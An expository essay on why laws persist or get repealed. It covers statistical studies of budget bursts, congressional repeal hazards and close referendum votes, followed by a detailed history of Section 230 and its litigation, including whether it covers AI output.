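
### Testing the theory with kurtosis

To find out whether bursts are common, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues looked at the whole range of government activity in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They reasoned that a government faces thousands of mostly unrelated problems, some getting worse and others easing, so the changes in these problems, taken together, should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If governments responded in proportion, yearly changes in budgets and laws would also follow a bell curve. But if governments ignore most problems until pressure builds and then overreact, there will be a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell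 curve would include.

Kurtosis measures this shape. It is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of a hundred programmes have no change in their budgets, one gains 50% and one loses 50%, the mean change is 0, the variance is 2 × 50² ÷ 100 = 50, and the fourth moment is 2 × 50⁴ ÷ 100 = 125,000. The kurtosis is therefore 125,000 ÷ 50² = 50.

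None of the 32 series from the three countries was normally distributed. The table shows some of the American results. L-kurtosis is a related measure that is less sensitive to single extreme values.

| Yearly or election-to-election changes in | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 | 0.123 |
| Presidential election results, by county | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| Topics of new statutes | 21.02 | 0.25 |
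| Topics of *New York Times* stories | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Topics of bills introduced in the Senate | 66.00 | 0.23 |
| Federal budget authority in 62 categories | 66.47 | 0.48 |

Budgets had the most extreme pattern in all three countries. Baumgartner and colleagues put this down to friction, because budgets have to get through more stages and more people than other decisions. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found the same general pattern of small changes and occasional large ones in many Western democracies. In most of them, the pattern was stronger for budget increases than for cuts.

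The results for laws are less clear. On L-kurtosis, new statutes score the same as presidential elections and slightly below newspaper stories, although passing a law is much harder than changing what a newspaper covers. Friction can't fully explain bursts, since newspapers have little of it, and Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that people copying each other may also produce them. The measures are uncertain too. A few extreme values can greatly raise ordinary kurtosis, as the Senate bills show, and Workman (2024) notes that scholars disagree about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory describes.

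The statutes series records how each year's laws divide among 19 topics, so a clause that drew little public attention could survive or disappear without affecting it. The data therefore support the idea that governments change course in bursts, but show little about what a burst does to any particular rule. According to the 2006 essays, nobody can predict when a burst will come or how it will end.

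### What to expect once people notice

The theories lead to different expectations about a quiet-period rule that suddenly gets attention.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Increasing returns | The rule survives if people have had time to invest in it, and some former opponents defend it |
| Veto points | A majority may want repeal but can't clear the last hurdle |
| Fading interest | The rule falls easily once someone tries to repeal it |
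| Drift and layering | The text survives, and the argument is about updates, exemptions and additions |
| Punctuated equilibrium | The rule changes substantially if its image shifts and a new venue takes it up, and otherwise changes little |

A good comparison would cover several rules on one subject that legislators adopted at different times but that attracted attention at the same time. If increasing returns help rules last, the older ones should survive more often, especially where companies have spent the most on complying. Punctuated equilibrium gives less reason to expect age to matter. It predicts that a rule's image will change or a new venue will become involved before legislators repeal it, so a repeal that came before either would count against the theory.

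Older rules may be repealed less often simply because weak rules tend to go first. Suppose half of a hundred rules are weak, with a 20% chance of repeal each year, and the other half have a 2% chance. Legislators repeal about 11% of the rules in the first year. After ten years, most of the weak rules are gone and the yearly rate has fallen to about 4%, even though no individual rule has become harder to repeal.

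Who defends a rule can help show why it has lasted. Suppose companies that fought an audit requirement when the state adopted it now oppose repeal because they have built their systems around it. Increasing returns would explain why they changed sides, but veto points, fading interest and the early loss of weak rules would not. If only the original supporters defend the rule and it survives because repeal fell two votes short, veto points are the better explanation. Comparing it with a similar rule in a state where repeal takes only a simple majority would help confirm this.

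## How long laws last: repeal records and close votes

Researchers have tested some of these explanations using records of what happened to laws after they passed. Political scientists have mostly listed federal laws and noted which ones Congress later repealed. Freitas-Groff compared state policies that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, which gives better evidence of how much the original decision mattered.

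### Repeals of landmark laws

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa took the landmark federal laws from 1951 to 2006 on a list compiled by David Mayhew, another political scientist. He used Westlaw, a legal database, to record every formal repeal of one of their provisions. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he describes how he estimated the hazard of repeal, which is the chance that a law is repealed during a given two-year Congress if it hasn't been repealed already.

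A hazard differs from a simple count because it accounts for the shrinking number of laws at risk. If Congress repeals 6 of 100 laws in one period and 6 of the remaining 94 in the next, the count stays the same but the hazard rises from 6% to 6.4%. Researchers must also account for laws that were still intact when their study ended. A law from 2004 with no repeal by 2006 survived two years, and the data don't show what happened in the third. Survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease, counts the two years and assumes nothing about the rest.

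Ragusa found that the hazard of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily. Increasing returns or the early repeal of weak laws could explain the fall, but neither explains the rise. If weak laws were repealed first, the hazard would be highest at the start. A more likely reason for the rise is that the coalition that passed a law often keeps some power for several years. Ragusa's other estimates fit this explanation. The hazard is about 20% lower when the enacting party still controls at least one chamber, and about 25% lower when the two parties divide control of the government. If these effects multiply, as they do in most models of this kind, a hazard of 10% per Congress falls to 10 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 6% when both apply. Divided government at enactment also made laws more durable, though Ragusa could detect this only by following laws for long enough.

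He counts a law as repealed as soon as Congress removes one provision. In August 2010 he used the model to forecast whether Congress would repeal any of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, which had passed five months earlier. He put the chance of some repeal in the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House and 59% if they won both chambers. If Republicans took full control of government in 2012, he estimated a 69% chance in the Congress that followed. He warned that these figures were high mostly because the law was so large, and guessed that it had 1,300 provisions.

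Republicans did win the House, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a section of the act that would have made businesses file a tax form for every supplier they paid more than $600. Ragusa had named that section as one some Democrats also wanted to drop. By his definition the act now counted as repealed, although it survived more than fifty later repeal votes.

The chance that Congress repeals any one clause is much smaller. If all 1,300 provisions were equally likely to be repealed, independently of each other, a 52% chance of losing at least one would mean that each provision's chance of repeal, p, satisfies (1 − p)^1300 = 0.48. That makes p about 0.06%, or roughly one in 1,800 per Congress. The average chance is probably higher, because a single bill can repeal many provisions together. Even so, Congress can change most of its big acts while leaving nearly all of their clauses alone, so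 a clause in a large act may last simply because it is one of so many.

### Returning majorities

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later studied only major repeals. No government publication lists them, so they searched old newspapers, reference books and histories. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), they count 89 between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per Congress. Congress repealed monetary laws in the 1890s, for example, and a series of tax laws in the 1920s. In the 1940s it repealed the Chinese Exclusion Acts, which had barred most Chinese immigrants.

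Repeals came in clusters. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), a summary of the work, explains that Congress repeals most when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in opposition. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to undo, and its members are willing to let their leaders push the bills through. Each condition strengthens the other's effect. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, after four decades without control of both, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%. If the probability had been 5%, it would have risen to about 15%. For a majority that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference to the probability of repeal.

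The Republican majorities of the late 1990s repealed the national speed limit, which dated from 1974, and the main cash welfare programme for poor families, which dated from 1935. They also repealed central parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The welfare and banking laws were more than sixty years old and had long since passed the decade when repeal is most likely. The welfare programme had well-organised beneficiaries, and opponents of the banking law were also well organised. Even a low risk of repeal in each Congress adds up over sixty years, especially if an unusually determined majority arrives.

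Congress was especially likely to repeal tax laws, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. It was also more likely to repeal a law after voters had removed the members who passed it, and less likely when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart.

Repealing a law is harder than passing one, although the formal steps are the same. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, says that the sponsor of a new law can adjust its content until enough members agree and trade votes with those who don't care about it. A repeal can only restore the earlier policy, so its sponsor has much less to offer. A party will also defend a law that voters associate with it, even if the law has faults. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted sixty years of bills into repeals, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and new laws. They found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, after allowing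 for other differences between the bills.

Researchers have found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Members give that reason, but partisan conditions predicted repeals much better. If that is right, Congress can't be counted on to find and remove a little-noticed clause just because it turned out to be a mistake.

Ragusa applied the theory to the Congress elected in 2024. Republicans had promised to repeal the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. He expected most of both laws to survive because the subsidies went to powerful companies and many Republican districts, and because Republicans had not been out of power for long. He added that if the laws' core elements survived this Congress, repeal would become much less likely. In July 2025 Congress increased the tax credit for chip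 factories but ended several clean energy credits early. He was therefore right about the CHIPS Act but partly wrong about the Inflation Reduction Act, since the benefits to local districts did not protect all of the energy credits.

### What the federal records leave out

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, argued that conditions at enactment, particularly divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate, influence whether later Congresses leave a significant law untouched or soon strengthen or weaken it. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal domestic programmes through their spending. They rejected the common belief that programmes never die, and found that a programme's survival depended heavily on how far the party balance in Congress had moved since its creation.

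These researchers define change so differently that their results can't be combined into a single rate of repeal.

| Researchers | What they followed | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ragusa | Landmark laws, 1951–2006 | Repeal of at least one provision |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Federal law, 1877–2012 | Major repeals found in newspapers and histories |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant federal laws | Later laws that strengthened or weakened the original |
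| Berry, Burden and Howell | Federal domestic programmes | The end of a programme or a change in its size |

None of these studies measured how much public attention a law got when Congress passed it. Ragusa measured attention using Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, but for the period in which Congress might repeal a law, which may be decades after it passed.

Mayhew's list of laws is hard to use for comparing quiet rules with noticed ones. He chose laws partly because journalists at the time considered them important and partly because policy experts did later, so most of the list consists of laws that people noticed. A quiet clause can get in only as one provision of a famous act. Searching newspapers for repeals has the same weakness, because it would miss any clause that Congress dropped without coverage. A better comparison would require drawing provisions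 at random from the statute book, counting the news stories about each one in the year it passed, and then tracing what happened to each.

### Close votes as a natural experiment

A record of repeals also can't show whether a surviving law made any difference, since Congress might have passed it a few years later anyway. Freitas-Groff's research addresses this problem. He notes that Oregon has an income tax and neighbouring Washington doesn't, seemingly because of choices the two states made nearly a century ago. He wanted to know whether such cases are typical.

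He collected the results of referendums held since 1900 in a subset of US states, keeping those within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. This gave him more than 800 policies. He then searched the historical record to find out whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years.

The study looks only at close votes, using a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because a policy that won 70% of the vote was much more popular than one that won 30%, and a difference between them decades later might only mean that opinion had stayed the same. A policy that won 50.4% and one that won 49.6% had almost the same support, and the weather or another contest on the ballot could have reversed the results.

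Researchers who use the method usually plot the later outcome against the vote margin and fit a line or curve on each side of the threshold. In its simplest form the equation is:

in force later = a + b × passed + f(margin)

Here "passed" is 1 if the policy won and 0 if it lost, f(margin) is a smooth curve relating support to the outcome, and b is the size of the jump at the threshold. Other influences, such as a state's wealth or politics, should change gradually with the margin, so a sudden jump at exactly 50% must come from the vote itself. The method fails if somebody can push results just over the threshold, which is difficult in an election with many thousands of voters. It also measures the effect only for policies near the threshold.

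In *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff reports that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Most of the failed policies that were later adopted passed within the first few years or decades, and few passed after that.

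Right after the vote, the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers in the share of policies in effect is 100 points, because every winner takes effect and no loser does. A century later it is about 40. Repeal of the winners accounts for a little over 20 points of that drop, and later adoption of the losers accounts for nearly 40. A narrow winner's average risk of repeal was about 0.2% a year. For these policies, it would have been more useful to ask who else was going to adopt them than whether anyone would repeal them, which is what people who study early rules tend to ask.

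The 40-point gap also understates the effect of winning when nobody would have tried again after a loss, because some losing campaigns did try again and won. Freitas-Groff corrects for this with a method that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein developed for school bonds, and estimates an effect of about 60 points. In an invented example, if a victory adds 60 points to the chance that a policy is in force, and a third of the losers win on a single retry, the losers gain 60 ÷ 3 = 20 points. The gap between winners and losers is then 40 points. The correction requires the second victory to have the same effect as the first, which he calls a fairly strong assumption.

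### How quickly the effect fades

Freitas-Groff estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years, meaning that the gap between winning and losing proposals takes that long to halve. If the gap kept halving at that pace, it would be 100 × 2^(−t/50) percentage points after t years, but the estimates don't follow that curve.

| Years since the vote | Gap with a constant 50-year half-life | Gap he estimated |
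|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points | 100 points |
| 50 | 50 points | about 50 points |
| 100 | 25 points | about 40 points |

The gap halved over the first fifty years, shrinking by about 1.4% a year, then fell from 50 to 40 points over the next fifty, or about 0.45% a year. If the slower rate continued, the gap would still be about 26 points after 200 years, compared with about 6 if it had kept halving every fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives a looser bound. He expects the gap after 200 years to be considerably more than 16 points, which is what would remain if the second century removed the same proportion as the first.

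Policies that people keep fighting over get reversed or adopted early, just as weak laws are repealed first, so the ones left after fifty years are mostly those nobody argues about. The slowdown therefore doesn't mean that any single policy became harder to change.

The hundred-year figure also comes from the oldest votes in the sample, since only referendums held before about 1923 have a hundred years of history. Voters then decided questions such as how to run railways and whether to ban alcohol, in states with far smaller governments. Policies from the 1990s may turn out differently, but their hundred-year outcomes won't be known until the 2090s.

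Freitas-Groff concludes that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average. The gap in the table adds up to nearly 60 extra years during the first century, so the rest depends on the slow decay continuing into the second century. Charities that campaign for policies have usually assumed a benefit of about five years, and the measured part alone is more than ten times that.

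### Defeats that voters reversed

Local votes on protecting land suggest less lasting effects. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 referendums in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012 on whether to fund buying or preserving open land, usually through a tax or borrowing. They also used regression discontinuity, comparing towns where a measure narrowly passed with towns where one narrowly failed. They checked that the two groups had similar incomes, education and housing, and that results didn't bunch suspiciously on the winning side. Their estimates differed by a factor of about ten from those they got by comparing all the towns that passed a measure with all those that rejected one.

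Over the next five years, towns that had narrowly rejected a measure held an average of 0.47 more referendums than towns that had narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the towns where a measure failed tried again and over a quarter succeeded. They admit that the method measures only the difference between the two groups. Part of that difference could come from towns that approved a measure, bought their land and stopped holding referendums.

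Support also rose between votes. Where the first measure had failed by less than ten points, the margin improved by 10.7 points at the next attempt. The researchers couldn't tell whether voters had grown used to the idea or the first result had been unusually low for that town.

If about a quarter of narrowly defeated measures pass within five years, the gap between winners and losers drops from 100 points to about 72. With a 50-year half-life, the gap would still be 93 points after five years. So the advantage of winning faded much faster for land measures than for the typical state policy in Freitas-Groff's data.

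The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Freitas-Groff also found that losing proposals mostly catch up early, and Gill and colleagues looked only at the early years. They also counted any later land measure, even one for a different farm, because their database rarely identifies the property, whereas Freitas-Groff asks whether the same policy, or a version of it, is in force. Money is also easier to renegotiate than a ban, since a council that loses a vote on $5 million can come back and ask for $3 million.

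Freitas-Groff sees the same pattern in his own material on taxes. As with the rejected proposals in Congress mentioned earlier, the losing side often seems to get a weaker version later, and the effect of the first vote may largely disappear. His samples of legislation and of referendums abroad are smaller and cover shorter periods, but their overall pattern resembles the one for American states.

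Passing a later measure didn't undo all the consequences of a defeat. On average, land conservation funding in towns that first voted no never caught up with funding in towns that first voted yes. Most towns that first voted no didn't pass a later measure, and follow-up proposals tended to ask for less money. Land that developers bought in the meantime may also have been permanently lost to conservation.

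### Fading interest

Freitas-Groff built a theoretical model to separate the possible reasons why close results last. Loss of public interest fits his data best. Interest in an issue rises and falls, and a referendum usually takes place when it is unusually high. Interest then drifts back towards its normal level (regression to the mean), and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went.

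He found no evidence that voters changed their minds because a policy had passed, or that policies built up support over time. This is some evidence against the view that rules survive by creating their own defenders, but it doesn't refute it, because many ballot measures don't pay anyone or require companies to build anything. He found only slight signs that passing a policy led to stronger versions of it or to a backlash. He didn't look at effects on other policies, so a ban on one farming practice might still affect other laws on farm animals without that effect appearing in his results.

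Persistence was similar across policy topics, for left- and right-leaning policies, and under different rules for getting a measure onto the ballot. This also supports fading interest as the explanation, since a cause tied to particular beneficiaries should have a stronger effect on some topics than others. Policies that he expected to attract more interest after the vote were less persistent, as were those with more news coverage beforehand or more people directly affected. He describes the difference as modest.

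Passing a very popular policy may make somewhat less difference in the long run, because many such policies would have passed eventually. In a later version of the paper, he simulates policies with more than 55% support and finds that the effect of passing them is about a quarter smaller after a century. He finds similar results in states where a measure needs more than a simple majority, but there are too few cases to be sure.

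The less newsworthy subjects produced the more persistent results, which seems to favour quiet-period rules, but a referendum is never a quiet event in the sense used here. Somebody had to get it onto the ballot, campaigns usually argued over it, and every voter who turned out could read the question. Even the least covered policy in the study got public attention that a clause in a thousand-page bill never gets.

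Referendums usually happen when interest in an issue is near its peak, so interest is likely to fall afterwards, which protects the result. When a rule passes with little public attention, whether interest stays low depends on the subject. A rule about a technical standard may stay protected for decades. Rules on AI hiring software and self-driving cars passed before most people had come across either, so interest had much more room to rise than to fall. In Freitas-Groff's data, policies likely to gain attention after the vote persisted less.

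## Section 230: an internet liability rule that few noticed in 1996

Section 230 looks like an exception to the pattern in Freitas-Groff's data. Congress passed it with little public attention, it later became one of the most disputed laws in American technology policy, and its central sentence hasn't changed since 1996.

### Two lawsuits and a bill

American law has long held publishers liable for what they print, while booksellers and others who only distribute other people's words are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the particular illegal content. This rule grew out of obscenity prosecutions of bookshop owners in the 1950s and 1960s, as Kosseff recounts in *What's in a Name?* (2019), and it meant that newsagents did not have to read every magazine they sold.

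In the early 1990s, two online services, CompuServe and Prodigy, were sued for defamation over material that other people had posted. CompuServe did little to police its forums, and in 1991 a federal judge in New York treated it as an electronic bookshop and dismissed the case. Prodigy was sued over a post that accused an investment bank and its founder, Jordan Belfort, of securities fraud, a crime to which Belfort later pleaded guilty. Prodigy marketed itself to families, hired moderators and used software to screen for offensive language. In May 1995, a New York state judge ruled that this made it a publisher, with the same potential liability as the author.

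A service that moderated its forums therefore ran a bigger legal risk than one that ignored them. Representative Chris Cox, a California Republican, read about the ruling in the *Wall Street Journal* and started drafting a bill to reverse it, as he told the Senate in *The PACT Act and Section 230* (2020). He recruited Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and they introduced the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act on 30 June 1995, about five weeks after the ruling.

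Senators were more worried about online pornography. They had voted 84 to 16 to add Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act to a large telecommunications bill. The act set criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors, and many House members thought it violated free speech. In August the House added the Cox-Wyden bill to its own version of the telecommunications bill by 420 votes to 4, and nobody spoke against it.

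A conference committee then had to combine the two versions. According to Cox, 84 senators had already voted for Exon's provisions and didn't want to be seen changing sides on pornography, so the negotiators kept both. They also removed a ban on internet regulation by the Federal Communications Commission and added a sentence overriding state and local laws that conflict with the new section. President Clinton signed the act on 8 February 1996.

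### How little people noticed

Kosseff, who spent more than two years researching the law's history, writes that much of the debate over the telecommunications act was about landline issues, such as competition between local and long-distance phone companies, and that the internet was "a bit of a sideshow". Eric Goldman, a law professor who was already practising internet law at the time, recalls in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary* (2026) that even the industry didn't celebrate, because Exon's provisions had left executives afraid of going to prison.

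Neither of them gives a count of news stories. Online pornography was a prominent subject in 1995, but the question of who could sue whom drew little attention. Part of the Cox-Wyden bill's appeal was that it gave House members another way to respond to pornography online.

Accounts differ on how involved companies were. Cox says that no company or lobbyist prompted him to draft the bill, and that he and Wyden "heard barely at all" from the leading internet services. But Kosseff reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, worked on the text with the two congressmen, technology companies and civil liberties groups. Goldman adds that AOL, then a leading online service, played a key role, and that terms such as "interactive computer service" match its jargon. Cox may have started the bill on his own and had help later. Google and Facebook, later two of the biggest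 beneficiaries, did not yet exist, so the clause is a poor example of large companies writing their own rules.

### What the clause does

Section 230's first main provision bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects providers and users who, in good faith, restrict material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Congress exempted some claims, including those under federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

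When a defendant relies on the first provision, judges generally check whether the defendant provides or uses an online service, whether the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else supplied the content. The claim fails if all three are true. For example, if a diner posts a false review accusing a restaurant of poisoning him, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site. If the site's own staff wrote the review, the restaurant can sue the site.

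A site can also lose protection for content it helps to create. The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the creation or development of information. Cox considers "in part" and "development of" the most important words in the statute. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied them to Roommate.com, a website that required people looking for flatmates to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the site had helped develop the answers, even though the process was automated.

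### Surviving the law around it

Civil liberties groups challenged Exon's provisions on the day Clinton signed them, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of them as unconstitutional. The challenge did not cover Section 230, so that section stayed in force. Lawyers still call it Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, after the proposal that Cox and Wyden had opposed.

Goldman says Section 230's odd wording left the internet industry unsure what protection Congress had given it until two court rulings in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997.

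After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack on an AOL message board and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats. He complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but more appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that AOL, once warned, was like a bookseller who knows what is on the shelf. The text of Section 230 gave his argument some support, because it mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors.

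In November 1997 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against him. The judges reasoned that a distributor is a type of publisher, and that holding a service liable once it had been warned would defeat the law's purpose. A service couldn't investigate every complaint, so its safest choice would be to delete whatever people complained about. It would also have less reason to look for harmful posts, because finding one would give it the knowledge that made it liable.

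If the judges had accepted Zeran's argument, American websites would have had to respond to complaints or risk a lawsuit, even with the text of the law unchanged. The breadth of the law's protection therefore depended at least as much on this ruling as on the 1996 vote.

### How companies came to depend on it

Other courts followed *Zeran*, and more than 1,700 cases have now cited Section 230, by Goldman's count. He thinks much of the law's value is procedural, because judges can dismiss a weak case before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. Suppose a small review site faces ten lawsuits a year that it would eventually win. If an early dismissal costs $20,000 and a full defence $300,000, dismissing all ten early saves the site $2.8 million a year. Many people also never sue, because they expect to lose.

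Companies built businesses on this expectation. Cox lists Yelp, eBay, Facebook, Wikipedia and Amazon among the services that rely on material from their users. The law also protects individual users, for instance when they pass on something another person wrote.

The history of Section 230 resembles Pierson's account of increasing returns, since the rule came first and a large industry with a stake in it came afterwards. Cox said in 2020 that he had heard little from businesses in the 1990s, but that millions of websites would now have a stake in any attempt to amend the law.

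### What happened once people noticed

Kosseff wrote in 2019 that until a few years earlier, few people outside technology policy had known much about Section 230. By the time he wrote, it was constantly in the news. Some critics blamed it for letting platforms leave up harmful posts, and others for letting them take down conservative ones.

Congress has twice added exceptions to Section 230 while leaving its main rule in place. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a lawsuit by young women who said traffickers had advertised them there. Cox thinks the court was wrong, since there was evidence that Backpage had edited advertisements to disguise what they offered. In 2018 a judge let new plaintiffs proceed on that basis. Congress passed a sex-trafficking exception that year, with only two senators voting against it. In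 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which gives sites 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent once the person shown asks them to. Goldman says the act apparently overrides Section 230.

The Supreme Court has avoided ruling on the scope of Section 230. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student killed by terrorists in Paris argued that YouTube was responsible for recommending Islamic State videos. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan asked whether this was a job for Congress, since the justices were not the greatest experts on the internet. The Court found that a related claim against Twitter failed under anti-terrorism law, and sent the Google case back without deciding whether Section 230 applied. It later refused to hear a suit against Meta over a church shooting (Stohr, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*).

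By May 2024, members of Congress had introduced nearly 25 bills to amend Section 230 over two Congresses, according to techyes' *Section 230 tech liability shield sunset*. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House committee then proposed giving Congress 18 months to write a replacement before the law expired. In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the law two years after the bill's enactment, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025).

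A sunset is meant to break a deadlock in which most legislators want to change a rule but disagree about how. Suppose 40 of 100 senators want sites to remove more harmful posts, 35 want them to remove fewer lawful ones, and 25 like the present rule. Three quarters want a change, but neither reform can get 60 votes. If the rule had an expiry date, it would end unless Congress acted.

Repeal is not certain to pass. Goldman believes it would win by a huge margin if leaders ever scheduled a vote, because no powerful group still defends the law in public. But at a hearing in March 2026, senators appeared sceptical of full repeal and witnesses supported narrower reforms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Section 230 remains in force at the end of 2026.

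### Lawsuits over design

Courts have done more than Congress to narrow the law in recent years. Since 2022, nearly every state and thousands of families, school districts and local governments have sued social media companies for designing products that addict children. The plaintiffs say Section 230 doesn't apply to features such as endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, and notifications, because these are the companies' own choices.

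Both sides rely on the word "publisher". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, argues that deciding how much to show, for how long and to whom is what publishers do. A lawyer for Massachusetts answered that the law mentions publishers only to rule out the old liability for harm caused by other people's words, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta's Litigation Shield Under Fire in Massachusetts Court*. On his reading, a company that does what publishers do isn't protected from every claim about those activities.

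Several courts have sided with the states. Nevada's highest court ruled in a 2025 TikTok case that Section 230 bars claims about the content of videos but not about "content-neutral design features", and it applied that ruling to Meta in April 2026. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), also let that state's case against Meta proceed. A month earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for features that harmed a child's mental health, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Meta has asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not its platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

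In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid being sued, so a company that fails to get a case dismissed must usually wait for a final judgment before appealing. More than 3,000 lawsuits can go ahead, as Mion reports in *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026). The appeals court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims. The trial judge's earlier ruling that it blocks some of them, which she called "a fairly significant limitation", stands for now.

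The decision matters most for its effect on the law's procedural value. The advocacy group EFF fears that smaller services will delete lawful posts to avoid legal bills (Cope, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, 2026). If the small review site above lost its early motions and had to defend all ten cases in full, it would spend the $2.8 million a year that the shield had saved it.

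Lawyers also disagree over how much weight older rulings deserve. Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), objects that the Massachusetts judges interpreted Section 230 from scratch after courts had decided over a thousand cases under it. But state courts don't have to follow federal appeals courts, and the Supreme Court had never settled the question. In August 2026 Meta asked the Supreme Court to review the Nevada ruling. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) counts eight federal and state courts on Meta's side and four against, though a company seeking review has reason to emphasize disagreement. According to MLex (2026), Meta has also sought review of the Massachusetts decision.

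### Does it cover what AI writes?

Section 230 protects a service only from claims about content that someone else provided. It clearly covers a search engine that displays a user's post word for word. Protection is less clear when a chatbot invents an accusation, because it is hard to identify anyone else who provided the content. An advertising tool that turns a customer's instructions into a picture is an intermediate case, because both the customer and the company's software contributed.

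Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI. Cox and Wyden said in 2023 that they opposed extending its protection to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* hearing that a program that writes poems or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and isn't protected, but remarks at a hearing have no legal force. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI explicitly, but Congress didn't pass it.

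Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. One reason is that AI companies have avoided raising the question. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company left Section 230 out of its defence and won in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact, given the warnings that came with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that companies avoid Section 230 because raising it could lead a court to rule that AI output isn't speech at all, which would also remove their constitutional protection. Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over defective product design.

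The closest thing to an answer came in March 2026 from a federal trial court in California. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had helped create unlawful advertisements. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that the judge allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that the tools could make Meta a creator of the content. It also notes that judges assume the allegations are true at that stage and that other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a growing reluctance among judges to apply the law's protection early in such cases. The firm probably doesn't welcome this trend, since it represents defendants in the social media litigation.

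The wording favours the plaintiffs, because it is hard to argue that a company that trains and runs a model has no part in creating what the model writes. The argument for protection is stronger when a system summarises a web page that somebody else wrote, and most future disputes will probably be about such cases.

### Did Congress mean it to be so broad?

Some critics argue that websites accepted Exon's restrictions in return for Section 230's protection, and that the protection should have ended when the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions. Cox replies that he and Wyden wrote their bill as an alternative to Exon's and that the House passed it without Exon's provisions. The order of events supports him, and Kosseff reaches much the same conclusion.

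Cox also rejects the claim that Congress was only protecting an infant industry. He says Congress wanted to avoid requiring websites to monitor everything their users post, and that such monitoring has become less practical as the internet has grown.

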